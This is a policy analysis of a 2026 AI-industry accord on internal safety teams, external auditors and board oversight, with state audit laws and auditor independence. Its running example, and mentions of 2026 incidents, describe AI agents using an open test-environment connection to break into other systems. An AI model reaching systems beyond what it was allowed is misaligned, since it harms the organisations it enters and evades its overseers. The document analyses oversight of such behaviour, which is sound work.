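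| External auditor | Specialists who test the rule again and read the incident records | The company, because the auditor cannot order a repair | Managers and the board committee | The contract leaves out test environments, or the company disputes the finding |
| Board committee | Directors, but only through other people's reports | Managers, under pressure from the committee | The directors | The committee accepts a promise and does not ask for proof |

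The engineers can close the connection in a minute, but somebody also has to search the logs for any agent that used it and change the setup so that no engineer can open another connection alone. The internal team's most useful contribution may be to insist on these further steps after the engineers have marked the problem as solved.

The internal team would probably miss the fault if it relied on sampling, because a random sample of 59 of the 400 environments would include the faulty one only about 15 percent of the time. A program that tests internet access from all 400 would take little effort and be much more reliable, although it would still miss an environment that nobody had listed.

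Managers are a likely cause of delay at this stage. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the attack on Hugging Face. According to the report, those concerns were ignored while executives pressed for faster testing. Under the accord, the teams that run and check the controls also report to the board committee. A warning could therefore reach someone who is not responsible for the release date, which would be an improvement if staff use that route.

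The external auditor's advantage is that it can compare the repair records with the current state of the environments and notice, for example, that engineers closed a connection in March and reopened it in June. This would show that the control failed in operation, even if every environment was isolated on the day of the visit. But Desai points out that a developer may respond to an unwelcome finding by disputing it or trying to narrow the audit's scope. If the auditor gives in, the directors may never learn that the problem came back.

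The board committee is the last layer in the accord's scheme, so nobody else has to act if it does nothing. Directors work part-time and depend on summaries. At a company whose founder controls the shareholder votes, the founder can replace directors who ask for too much. The fault could stay hidden from the public, and from any organisation an agent had broken into, unless the company disclosed it or a law required it to.

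### The dates set in December

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies met the government's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies also "will aim" to have a board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

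No date is set for finishing an audit, so the first committee meetings may take place before any external auditor has reported. The directors would then have to rely mostly on what the company's own staff tell them.

The order of the deadlines also makes the first audits difficult. A company can hire its auditor a month before it has adopted the standards the auditor will presumably apply. An auditor that wanted six months of evidence on a control that began at the end of January could not report before August 2027. It could report earlier on whether the control is well designed, or on controls the company already had.

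The White House also described the auditor's job differently in December. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, but the December statement assigns both the internal team and the auditor to "monitor model safety". Monitoring models is one of those controls, so an auditor that did it would later have to assess its own work. The difference may just be loose wording in a press statement, but the contracts will have to specify the auditor's job.

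The Jerusalem Post names no auditor for any of the six companies. Evaluators already work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and either company might nominate one, since the accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator". But most of these evaluators' work so far has been on the models. To meet the accord's description, they would also have to test the company's controls.

### Who may call themselves an independent auditor

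The main criticism of the accord is that it requires an independent assessment without defining who is qualified to do one, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, argues that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might give a team of specialists nine months and full access to its records, while the other might pay a former employee's consultancy for two weeks of interviews, and both could announce before the new year that they had hired an external auditor.

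Schellman sells such assessments and would gain from the minimum qualifications, quality checks and accreditation that Desai recommends. The criticism is still sound, because a promise to hire an "independent" auditor means little if each company can define "independent" for itself. The remedies are less certain to work, since certification did not keep Gujarat's pollution auditors honest. Desai also wants requirements that smaller developers can afford, which would matter more if governments extended the accord's terms beyond the six very rich companies it covers.

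The companies could adopt an existing definition of independence, such as the one in the AI Evaluator Forum's standard (AEF-1). Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that this standard has large gaps. The standard's check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs at the company, past consulting and pending job offers. It requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company they evaluate, but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Donors to an evaluator can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

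Bak-Coleman imagines a man who co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves to start an evaluation organisation. Their father, whom they had asked to invest in the company, funds the evaluation organisation through his charity. While the man is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. The case is exaggerated, but people do move between AI companies and evaluators. A few extra rules could deal with most of these conflicts of interest, for example by requiring evaluators to disclose relatives' shares and to refuse job offers from a company for a year after evaluating it.

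Bak-Coleman also raises the concern that evaluators may soften a report because they want the company to invite them back. Better disclosure would not solve this problem, and the accord leaves the pressure in place because each company can replace its auditor. A fixed term of several years would reduce the pressure if only the board committee could end the term early, and only with published reasons.

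### The case for a voluntary agreement

Supporters of the accord can point out that it is in place, while Congress has been unable to agree on a law. The companies had specific dates within about nine weeks of signing. According to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier report by a House task force on AI, and called consensus "elusive". A law based on that report might already have needed rewriting.

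The administration also prefers this approach on principle. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord is meant to balance regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including improvements in safety and security.

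There is a good argument for flexibility while experts still disagree about how to test AI models. New York's hiring law, for example, locked a crude measure of bias into its rules. The six companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and can change a bad standard faster than a legislature could. Under the accord, these steps could still become law later. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that "this is a start". According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, he also stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended.

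A joint promise may also be easier to keep than a separate one. If a single company delays a release to fix a control, its rivals gain customers. If all six have to satisfy an auditor, each loses fewer customers by delaying. But this works only if the audits are about equally strict, which the accord's undefined terms do not guarantee. The accord also does not bind developers that have not signed it, including Microsoft, Amazon and all Chinese companies.

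Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the same reporters that the consequences of hacking incidents will grow as models improve, and questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing". Experience with financial audits supports his doubt. The low-revenue companies that the SEC exempted from outside tests of their controls rarely paid for such tests voluntarily. The six AI companies are under much closer public scrutiny, so they will probably all hire an auditor, but they are less likely to all choose a demanding one.

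Trump justified self-policing by telling reporters that the models are so complex that it is "very hard" for somebody from outside to get into them. If that complexity makes government inspection impractical, it will also seriously hinder the accord's external auditors. Complexity is a better reason to give outsiders more time, staff and access than to rely on the companies.

### State laws that provide for outside audits

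Three states passed laws on outside AI audits in 2026, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, an advocacy group, commented on the wording of the Illinois bill and testified for the California ones, so it has reason to present them favourably.

Illinois has gone furthest. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires developers of frontier AI to have an independent outside audit every year, and sets rules for the auditor's access, record-keeping and publishing the results. Developers must also publish a plan for catastrophic risks and update it annually. The accord has no regular schedule and no duty to publish. Because developers write their own plans under the act, the value of the audit will depend on whether the auditor can criticise a weak plan or only check that the company follows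 it.

California has concentrated on the auditors. Under SB 813, a state agency will bring together working groups to develop standards for "independent verification organisations", the name that several American proposals use for outside AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out AI audits. This responds directly to Desai's criticism, but the protection will depend on what the state requires of auditors before registering them. If it required very little, the register would mainly give weak auditors an official listing.

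Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797 requires a state commission to study how to license these organisations and to recommend legislation. The coalition expects legislators to consider that legislation in early 2027.

The coalition argues that audit firms protect their reputations because a single fraud can destroy a firm, as happened to Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. But Andersen had approved Enron's accounts before Enron collapsed, so fear for its reputation was not enough. The state rules on access and publication are a better safeguard because they let others notice a bad audit earlier.

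### Federal proposals and cases in court

Trump still opposed federal legislation when the companies signed the accord, Duball reports. Members of Congress, industry and the executive branch have nevertheless proposed outside assessment of AI, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). Some of these proposals and the new state laws call for independent audits of particular uses of AI, and others for outside assessors who would certify models against specific claims or requirements. Others would create a single independent or semi-independent body to do the testing, have a government body approve AI systems before release, or place outside assessors inside AI companies.

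Requiring government approval before a model is released would be the biggest change, because the accord leaves the release decision to the company.

In the open-connection example, a government power to approve releases would matter most if the board committee failed to act. If someone had reported the fault, the government could hold back the next model until the company had repaired its test environments. It would also need skilled staff, which New York's consumer department lacked.

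Courts offer another route. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, argues that reducing the harm from AI takes "robust legal liability" as well as regulation. According to Duball, OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack. The suit alleges that the company broke a California law against computer misuse. Anthropic warned investors before its planned share sale that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Such cases give companies a financial reason to fix what auditors find, particularly if a court can see that managers ignored a warning. The risk of being sued may also tempt managers to ask for a narrow audit that will not put awkward findings on record.

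### Conditions for a useful assessment

Requiring companies by law to hire an auditor does not make the audit useful. Two weeks before the companies signed the accord, the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that a poorly designed auditing system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cited New York's hiring law as an example of a mandate too narrow to change what employers do.

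The accord meets the first condition fairly well. Its controls must address models that break into other systems, as happened in the 2026 incidents, and the internal team must check the controls themselves. It meets the second less well. The named risks are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to systems they should not enter. An auditor could cover all of these without examining whether a chatbot harms vulnerable users or a model discriminates against job applicants. The Illinois act's emphasis on catastrophic risk may leave a similar gap.

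Whether audits protect the public or the companies depends largely on who can read them. If only the directors see the report, a company can advertise that an independent auditor has examined its controls, and perhaps use this as a defence in court, without outsiders knowing how many faults the auditor found. Publishing a summary of the audit's scope, main findings and unfixed faults would make this harder. The six companies could agree to publish such summaries at their next meeting, without waiting for a law.

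The tests also have to measure what they are meant to. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) expects outside assessors to reduce conflicts of interest and bring a wider range of expertise, but calls reliable evaluations "notoriously difficult" to construct. It is also hard to predict how people will use a model, and experts disagree about which risks matter most. An auditor can establish fairly easily whether a test environment is connected to the internet, but not whether a model would try to use the connection, which is much harder. The first audits under the accord would do well to report the two conclusions separately.
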